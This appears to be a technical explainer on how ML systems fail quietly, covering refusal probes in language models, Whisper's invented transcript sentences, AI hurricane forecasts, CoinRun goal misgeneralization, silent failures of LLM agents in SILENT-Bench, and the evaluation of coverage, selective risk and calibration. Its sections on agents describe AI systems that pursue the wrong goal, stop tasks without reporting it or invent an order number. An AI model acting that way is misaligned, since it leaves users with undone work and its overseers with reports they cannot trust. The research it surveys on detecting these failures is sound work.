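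*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity on a sliding scale, using Polish names. Gemma-4-12B declined to discuss a few well-known athletes, mostly those whose names produced a weaker familiarity signal. The signal separated them from the other well-known athletes with an AUROC of 0.955.

Changing the familiarity signal also changed the model's behavior. When Brzezinka raised it, refusals on unknown names fell from 73% to zero. Lowering it raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Artificially raising the signal is therefore enough to make this model answer, although other signals also contribute in ordinary use. Among obscure and invented names, the familiarity signal hardly predicted which ones the model would refuse, but information in later layers did predict it.

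Brzezinka's probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four of the model families tested, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused without such interference. Qwen3-14B gave confident and mostly false answers about obscure people and places. These failures were quiet to a user, though an engineer with a probe could have found a warning signal inside the model. Such a signal is evidently not enough to make a model refuse if training never connected it to refusal.

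### Testing whether a probe reads the model or the question

A probe can appear to detect what a model knows when it is only detecting the type of question. For example, if a model refuses mainly when a question mentions 2025, a classifier that checks only for the year can predict many refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tried to rule this out with 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts, 153 were about obscure ones and 488 were about events after the models' training data ended.

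Kazei used probes to predict, before a model's first word, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the model's internals. One used the words of the question, and another used measurements such as its length. The third added the subject, and the fourth added both the subject and a label for the expected difficulty. The table shows how much more accurate a probe was than the best of the four.

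| Model | Advantage of the probe |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 points, within the normal variation between test runs |

The internals of the first two models therefore contain information about the coming refusal that is not available from the question. The Qwen probe had an advantage of at most about 3 points in predicting whether an answer would be right. But Llama's probes had an advantage of 21 to 25 points in predicting this on two other collections of trivia questions.

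Kazei had not systematically checked the reference answers, which makes the results on right and wrong answers less reliable. The results on refusals are less affected, because a mistaken reference answer cannot cause a refusal to be counted as an attempt.

### The opening words and the knowledge behind them

Kazei then pushed Qwen3-1.7B's internal state once along the direction that separated refusals from wrong answers, just before the model produced its first word. The pushes toward refusing were about 0.9 times the typical size of the internal state, and the pushes toward answering were about 1.2 times that size. Each row below covers 30 questions.

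| Original response | Push | Opened like a refusal | Final response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | Toward refusing | 97% | 30% refused |
| Refusal | Toward answering | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% refused |
| Right answer | Toward answering | 0% | 93% right |
| Right answer | Toward refusing | 63% | 57% right, 30% wrong |

Qwen's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Pushing the model's internal state in a direction linked to refusal made it nearly always begin this way, but in most cases it went on to answer the question anyway. Forcing the first word without this push produced about the same share of complete refusals, which suggests that the direction mainly controls how the response opens.

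It has less effect on what the model knows. When Kazei pushed refusals toward answering, most became wrong answers, so the model had mostly been refusing questions it could not answer correctly. Most right answers stayed right under the same push. But a push toward refusing turned 30% of the right answers into wrong ones, so the model's willingness to answer is not fully separate from its knowledge.

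These results support the earlier account in that a push in a single direction can change whether a response from Qwen or Gemma begins as a refusal, much as pushing the name features did for Ferrando and colleagues. But they also limit that account, because Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer by default and to refuse only when something in the question triggers a refusal. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal but none that marked an invented answer.

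Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like the models in the earlier account, refusing 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that training explains the difference. In its report on Llama 3, Meta describes a training stage that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, much like the relabeling that Kang and colleagues tested. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report that Gemma 2's training included examples that encouraged refusals, so the contrast may be less clear for Gemma. Kazei's models all had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

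### A late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

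Across the ten models, the score was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive, favoring an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Tracing the score to particular parts of each network showed that the parts favoring an answer tended to act in earlier layers and the parts favoring abstaining in later ones. Up to about 80% of the way through the network, the running total usually favored answering, even for questions on which the model finally abstained. When the later parts were too weak to reverse this, the model answered.

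The answer-favoring parts also had a stronger effect than the abstention-favoring parts. Wrongful abstentions almost disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answer-favoring parts by ten, but the model still answered some unanswerable questions when they multiplied the output of the abstention-favoring parts by as much as 1,000.

This looks more like Qwen's tendency to answer by default than a default refusal, and it also appeared in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. The findings may still be compatible with the name features in Gemma 2 2B, which were clearest in the middle layers, at the end of the name. Nguyen and colleagues measured effects at the end of the whole prompt, where the model begins its reply. A model could detect fairly early that a name is unknown, but that signal could still affect the reply too late or too weakly to produce a refusal.

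### Does reasoning help?

Developers commonly train reasoning models with rewards for correct final answers. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, then, as in Kang and colleagues' second version, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Longer reasoning may help a model find an answer, but this reward does not train it to abstain when it has not found one.

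AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions, subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Nguyen and colleagues cite it and two other evaluations as evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes poor abstention. The reasoning models in PhantomBench had a similar weakness.

Other newer results are more favorable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its research for general readers, states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning. The SimpleQA results suggest that reasoning does not by itself prevent abstention, since o4-mini declined 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, though both are OpenAI reasoning models.

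A model can learn to guess less if training rewards it for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added such a reward to the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

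## Where else have quiet failures been observed?

Weather models, speech recognizers, translation programs and agents that carry out tasks have also produced wrong outputs without warning. Some would puzzle any reader, while others looked right until someone compared them with a recording, a database or the actual weather.

### A hurricane forecast two categories too weak

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours as it strengthened to Category 5, the highest hurricane category. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast such a storm if its training data contained no storms nearly as strong.

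The model, FourCastNet, takes 20 atmospheric variables from across the globe, predicts their values six hours later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Sun and colleagues trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, since stronger storms have lower pressure. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

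They trained five copies of each version and ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts of Lee per version. In almost all the forecasts from the control version and the model trained on everything, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. That version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

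The same thing happened across all 20 Category 5 cyclones in the test. If a storm had already passed the 988 hPa cutoff when the forecast began, the model predicted that it would weaken. This resembles how image networks revert toward an average, except that the forecasts settled near the edge of the training range.

A resident reading such a forecast would have had no reason to doubt it, and a forecaster might have taken the agreement among 255 runs as a good sign. The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because all three versions did about equally well on global weather and cyclone paths. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that links wind and pressure in real cyclones. Forecasts broke it near the storm's center whether or not the training data included strong storms, so that check would not have identified the worse model.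 Comparing its forecast with a conventional physics-based one might have revealed the problem.

A few runs did fail loudly. They reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to blow up.

A warning about the input would have been more useful, but it would have needed careful design. The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which can have pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. An alarm that compared Lee's pressure with the lowest in the whole training set might not have gone off.

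The model did generalize from one ocean to another. Two further versions were trained without strong storms from a single region, the western Pacific for one and the North Atlantic for the other. Both predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in the missing region would intensify, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as the full model's. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help in this way, probably because different physical processes drive those storms.

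*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three models newer than FourCastNet on 178 cyclones. The best of them, FGN, was more accurate than a leading physics-based system at locating about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But FGN and a second model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of their forecasts was a poor guide to the likely error. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a dedicated cyclone database, now predicts intensity better than specialized regional models, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. All these models learned from data that include strong cyclones, so the results don't show how they would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

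### Sentences nobody spoke

In a recorded interview, a speaker said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI, transcribed this with small errors and then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When researchers ran the same recording a month later, Whisper added a different cooking instruction.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short segments of such interviews through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The researchers looked for transcripts that were longer than the human version and differed between the two runs, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because their method missed invented text that was the same in both runs.

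About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or made-up facts about a person. In one, the speaker described a boy with an umbrella, and the transcript added that he "killed a number of people". Another ended a retelling of Cinderella with "Thank you for watching!", which the researchers link to OpenAI's use of YouTube videos.

They argue that readers can easily correct an ordinary slip, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but not a whole invented sentence. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) considers invented text less of a problem when the recording contains speech, because reviewers can usually recognize it and filter it out. That is plausible for a reviewer who has the recording, but a doctor or court official who has only the text might not notice one invented sentence in an otherwise accurate transcript.

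Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses trigger the inventions. Speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of their recordings on average, compared with 15% for other speakers. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the segments from other speakers. But segments with inventions contained only slightly more silence than segments without them (29% against 26%).

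Recordings with no speech provide a more direct test, because the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) ran this test, and Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings, often stock phrases from subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model on their own collection in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate depends on clip length and other factors, so neither figure applies generally. Aparin and colleagues also found signs in Whisper's internal activations that it was about to invent text, so an engineer could have received a warning even though the transcript contained none.

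Whisper improved after an update in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran it on the 187 segments that December, only 12 still produced invented text. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favors the other services. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) later tested four other recognizers on files of pure noise, and they wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own system, trained to take account of unclear signals, did so for 4.5%.

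Developers also train other speech recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this could pass the fault on. But *Calm-Whisper* reports that one of these recognizers, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper does on long recordings.

An empty transcript is the right answer for a silent recording. If part of a recording is unclear, a recognizer could fail loudly by marking that passage "inaudible", as human transcribers do.

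### English transcripts of a French sentence

*Knowing when you don't know*, a 2021 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a test of three commercial speech recognizers. The author set them to English and played them a French sentence about work shattering people's lives "like a heavenly catastrophe" (in translation). Google's recognizer returned "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste." Amazon's and IBM's outputs made no more sense.

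This was a single sentence, so it gives no error rate, and the services have changed since. A reader of the post objected that a user who selects English wants the program to assume English. The program could respect that choice and still fail loudly by returning its best attempt with a note that the audio does not sound like English. The post's author told another reader that programs for identifying languages are accurate and need little computing power.

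Any English speaker would see that the transcript is garbled, so the failure is loud to a reader. But it would be quiet to software that accepts the text and passes it on, for example to a program that ranks job applicants by what they said in a video interview.

### Translations of meaningless strings

Google Translate used to produce fluent phrases from meaningless input. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) lists random vowels, a single Japanese character typed repeatedly and random typing on a Thai keyboard among the triggers. It also translated one Telugu character, repeated many times, as "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)". People collected these outputs as jokes, and nobody seems to have measured how common they were.

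By 2021, most of the examples no longer worked. A reader of the blog quoted Google as saying that general improvements, including a single model trained on many languages at once, had made the system more robust. The newer model turned the Telugu string into a row of "sh" sounds. Later, Translate returned the string unchanged, so a user could see immediately that it had translated nothing.

Fluent mistranslations are riskier when the source text is meaningful and the user cannot read it than when the user has typed random characters. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), people judged translations of texts from subject areas outside the training data. On average, 35% of the neural network's translations were at least partly fluent but failed to convey the meaning, compared with 4% for statistical systems, the previous technology. Statistical translations conveyed more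 of the meaning but were much less fluent. For passages from the Koran, the judges rated 2% of the statistical translations fluent and 36% of the neural ones. The move to neural networks therefore made failures on unusual text harder to notice for anyone who read only the translation.

Neural translation systems sometimes fail visibly too. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish detached translations, which are unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat the same words. They traced both to particular kinds of faulty training examples. A reader would spot the repetition without knowing the source language, but might accept a fluent detached translation. Both kinds are rare on clean, ordinary text, according to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023).

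### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

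During training, running to the end and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the agents had no reason to prefer the coin. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

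Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of capability, which they illustrate in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the images an agent receives. An agent that gets stuck or dies has obviously failed, but one that runs smoothly to the wall looks competent to a viewer who does not know about the coin. Anyone who knows about it can see the mistake as it happens, and a developer who records the score will see a zero.

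Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make the failure loud by letting the agent ask for help. Whenever it asked, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the next action. The researchers first had the agent ask when it was uncertain about its next move. This raised its score over 1,000 test levels, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level.

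They then applied Deep-SVDD, an established method for detecting unusual inputs, to the game's images and to the agent's internal features. It did no better than asking for help at random moments, and random requests clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty. Random requests probably did well because many came early in the level, when help was still useful.

The detectors seem to have failed because the agent had never learned to represent the coin. To check this, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). An engineer inspecting those features would therefore have found little or no sign that the coin had moved.

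In later work, some of the same researchers found that sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule that has the agent ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. The agent does not need to recognize what has changed, but it asks for help only after a delay, which would be too late if it had already done something irreversible.

Detectors for game-playing and robotic agents have since improved on some tests. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 15 detectors in six environments, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.958. The paper recommends testing detectors on kinds of anomalies their developers could not tune for, so this score may not carry over to new kinds of change.

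### Agents that stop before the job is done

Language-model agents use software tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected runs by such agents in a benchmark called SILENT-Bench. They define a silent failure as a run that misses its goal but produces no error or crash. The failure is an *omission* if the agent stops while the goal is still achievable, and a *harmful action* if one of the agent's steps, called the decisive step, makes the goal unachievable.

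In the main set of 660 runs, Llama 3.1 8B served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeded only if the company's database ended up in the right state. The agent failed in 596 runs (90%), but it is a small model from 2024, so this rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to check when the goal had become unreachable. They could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the failures (11%) and classed the rest as omissions. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop.

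In a typical omission, a larger Llama model looked up a customer's details and then politely transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to a reservation. Nothing in the record showed an error. In another failed run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up, #W0000000. The shop's system returned a message that no such order existed, and the agent soon gave up.

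These examples show that "silent" failures in SILENT-Bench are not always quiet. A customer who is sent back to a human can tell that the agent did not finish the job, just as a user can tell when a model declines a question. The made-up order number also left an error message in the log, where a developer could find it. To study the hardest cases, Naagarajan and Streif excluded every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes from several sets of runs.

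Companies often monitor agents by using another language model to check whether a run succeeded, but this did not work here. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its probabilities ranked failures above successes no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.433). One difficulty is that some requests require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

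A better signal was the distance between the agent's internal numbers and those in successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.787 on the main set but only 0.624 on the failures without tool errors. Even with its performance on the main set, only one alarm in four would be a real failure if 5% of an agent's runs failed and the alarm went off for 10% of the successful runs.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods for finding the step where a run went wrong. On the sets with many omissions, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method that used the run's contents. This rule did well because an omission has no decisive step, so the researchers had labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. For failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

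An agent could make an omission loud by ending with "I have not changed your reservation." A company could also check the database automatically, but only if it knew the correct final state, which the benchmark provides and a real customer's request usually does not.

### Who could have noticed?

The table orders examples from the five kinds of system roughly by how easily a person could have noticed the error.

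| Output | Who could find it implausible | What would confirm the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English transcript of French speech | Any English speaker | The recording |
| Agent running past the coin | Any viewer who knows the aim of the game | The score |
| Exchange request for order #W0000000 | Probably someone who knows the shop's order numbers | The shop's records |
| Fluent translation unrelated to its source | Someone who can read the source | The source text |
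| Forecast of a Category 3 storm | Perhaps a forecaster with other forecasts to compare | The storm itself |
| Plausible invented sentence in a transcript | Often nobody who has only the text | The recording |
| Polite handover with the booking unchanged | Often nobody who has only the conversation | The booking record |

Only the hurricane forecast had to be checked against later facts. In the other cases, the evidence already existed when the system produced its output, but someone had to look at it. Checking every transcript against its recording would take much of the time that automatic transcription saves, so an invented sentence can stay in a medical or court record even when the recording that disproves it is available.

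## How do tests after training find where confident answers stop being right?

After training, testers check a model's answers on inputs for which they already know the right answer or know that there is none. The most common test measures accuracy on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data but don't train on. A good score is strong evidence that the model will do well on inputs like its training data, but weak evidence about other inputs, because models with equal scores can behave very differently on them.

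### Fifty networks with nearly equal scores

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

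The researchers also compared the labels that pairs of copies gave to the same photograph. On average, two copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs in 113 of the classes, and on 51% of photographs in ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in more varied settings.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. A simple epidemic model has the same problem. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.5, D = 5 days and β = 0.4, D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so early case counts can't distinguish them, but they predict different peaks. In the researchers' simulation, two settings that fitted the early data equally well predicted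 peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

With underspecification, only some copies of a model may have a particular fault, so developers can learn little about a retrained copy by testing an earlier one. This differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data, which tends to give every well-trained copy the same fault. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier trained on such photographs gains accuracy by relying on the ink.

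A model's confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from it. A clinic using the fifth type could not have chosen between the two models from their held-out results.

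### When more held-out data would not help

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% within that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The second network's task was easy because its input contained the answer, but no one could have told from the scores in the training range which network would fail outside it.

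They also proved a limit on what any test within the training range can do. Suppose that two possible patterns differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount ε within the range, and that a tester has *n* measurements with random noise of standard deviation σ. For at least one of the patterns, the tester's chance of identifying it correctly is no higher than

Φ(√*n* ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, the limit is Φ(0.25), or 60%, which is little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 measurements it is Φ(2.5), or 99%, so it hardly restricts the tester at all. The proposition therefore matters when the data are noisy and the patterns nearly coincide. It doesn't apply to the sine example, which had no noise.

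Even with little noise, a standard method called cross-validation often chose the wrong pattern. Developers using it repeatedly hold out a different part of the training data and score candidate models on that part. Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose among four ways of representing x. It picked the periodic one in 81% of 300 trials and otherwise picked polynomials that closely follow the sine wave within the training range. When they instead scored the candidates on a narrow strip of data just outside that range, they picked the periodic one every time. This requires labeled examples from beyond the range, which a developer may not have.

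The same gap appears in medical images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to distinguish tumor from normal tissue in slides from three hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.998 on held-out slides from those hospitals but only 0.754 on slides from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently.

### Designing the test

A test for quiet failures has to include inputs that the training process would not have supplied. A reasonable design has five steps:

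1. Choose several families of inputs, from ordinary to nonsense. For the surname classifier, these could be held-out surnames, surnames with unusual spellings, and place names. For a language model, they could be questions about famous things, obscure things and invented things. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build such families: splitting an existing test set by a feature such as skin type, collecting or altering inputs so that they differ from the training data in a known way, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it should not.
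2. Check that the nonsense inputs have no right answer. Hinton is both a village and a surname, so it does not belong among the place names. For invented names, the tester can search a large body of text, as the makers of PhantomBench did.
3. Add answerable questions that resemble the nonsense ones, so that a model gains nothing by declining everything. The resemblance has to be close. When Jung and Gonen had two people rate samples of names, the invented entities seemed as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, so a model might decline some of them because they are vague.
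4. Set the rule for accepting an answer before looking at the test results, using separate data. The rule might be "accept any answer with a confidence of at least 0.5". A tester who adjusts it afterwards can make almost any model look better than it is.
5. Report the results for each family separately, including how many answerable inputs the system declined.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) split about 10,000 labeled CIFAR-10 photographs at random into two halves. They used one half to choose a confidence threshold and the other to measure the error rate among answers that met it. For a target of at most 2% errors, the measured rate was 1.5%. Their method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the error rate stays within the target, but only for new inputs from the same distribution as the photographs used to set the threshold, so the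 guarantee doesn't cover nonsense inputs.

### A worked example with 1,000 inputs

Two numbers describe a system that accepts some answers and declines to give others. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system's answer is accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted answers:

coverage = accepted answers / all inputs

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

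Suppose someone tests a model on 500 ordinary inputs, 300 unfamiliar ones and 200 nonsense ones. Accepted answers reach the user without a warning, so every wrong accepted answer is a quiet failure.

| Family | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk | Quiet failures, share of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (500) | 440 | 15 | 45 | 91% | 3.3% | 3% |
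| Unfamiliar (300) | 140 | 60 | 100 | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| Nonsense (200) | 0 | 130 | 70 | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| All (1,000) | 580 | 205 | 215 | 78.5% | 26.1% | 20.5% |

A held-out test would cover only the first row and give a selective risk of 3.3% (15 of 455 accepted answers were wrong). Across all three families, the risk is 26.1% (205 of 785).

Coverage is the useful figure for comparing models on nonsense inputs, because it equals the rate of quiet failures on those inputs. Selective risk doesn't help, because it is 100% for any model that accepts at least one nonsense input. Of the 215 declined inputs, the 70 nonsense ones are successes and the other 145 are loud failures.

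### Trading coverage for risk

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test, the CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of photographs if it answered all of them. These are some other points on its curve:

| Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- |
| 96.0% | 4.9% |
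| 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% |

So declining about a fifth of the photographs removed most of the errors. The curve can also be used to compare warning signals. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, accepting the answers with the highest softmax confidence gave an error rate of 10%. Accepting the answers that varied least when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network gave an error rate of more than 20%.

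*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A developer can set the highest acceptable risk and look for the greatest coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and look for the smallest risk. A medical service might start with the risk, while a company with only enough staff to review 10% of its cases by hand would set a minimum coverage of 90%.

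### Why the boundary keeps moving

In the worked example, the share of quiet failures rises from 3% to 20% to 65% across the three families. The model becomes unreliable gradually. The three families are a simplification, because unfamiliar inputs range from slightly obscure to almost unknown, and a test with ten families would probably show a smoother rise.

The figures also depend on the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold left 380 right and 5 wrong accepted answers on ordinary inputs, 90 right and 20 wrong on unfamiliar ones, and 60 accepted answers on nonsense. Quiet failures would fall to 1%, 7% and 30% of the three families, and overall selective risk would fall to 15.3%, but the user would receive 110 fewer right answers. If the limit of acceptable use were a 10% rate of quiet failures, unfamiliar inputs would fall outside it at the first threshold and inside it at the second.

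PhantomBench's questions about existence and meaning showed that wording matters for language models, and smaller changes can also have an effect. Lovering et al. (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, found that word order, word choice and word frequency all affect models' probabilities. Given two options, GPT-4o mini often picked the first and Llama 3.1 8B the second, regardless of how likely the prompt implied each one was. A test that uses only one wording may therefore be measuring a bias like this, so testers should try several.

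The overall risk depends on the mix of inputs, even if the model and threshold stay the same. If a service receives 95% ordinary inputs, 4% unfamiliar ones and 1% nonsense, the rates in the table give a selective risk of 4.8% instead of 26.1%. Both figures are correct for their own mix, so a single overall number means little unless the tester also reports the mix they chose. With separate rates for each family, a company can work out the risk for its own mix.

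### Measuring calibration

Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers pass the threshold. A developer who wants to use confidence as an actual probability also needs to know whether it is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

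ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 are right. The other has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 ordinary and 50 unfamiliar inputs, all with a confidence of 0.80. If the model is right on 48 of the ordinary inputs and 32 of the unfamiliar ones, its accuracy is 80% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But the model is 16 points underconfident on the ordinary inputs and 16 points overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. Calibration, like selective risk, therefore needs to be reported separately for each family of inputs.

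The result can also depend on how the tester chooses the bins, especially when the test set is small. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right label and 0 for the others). Neither measure applies directly to nonsense inputs, so researchers usually report how confident the model was on them.

### Calibration on shifted images

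*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how calibration holds up as inputs change. The study applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs, each at five strengths. As the distortions became stronger, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method tested.

Good calibration on ordinary inputs did not carry over to heavily altered ones. Temperature scaling, with its constant chosen on held-out data, worked well on ordinary photographs and mild distortions, but its calibration error rose significantly on strong distortions. When the researchers replaced many input values with random ones in a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no adjustment. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best overall,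 and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer network designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas older networks were typically overconfident. One of the three, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the newer networks' calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older networks' error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

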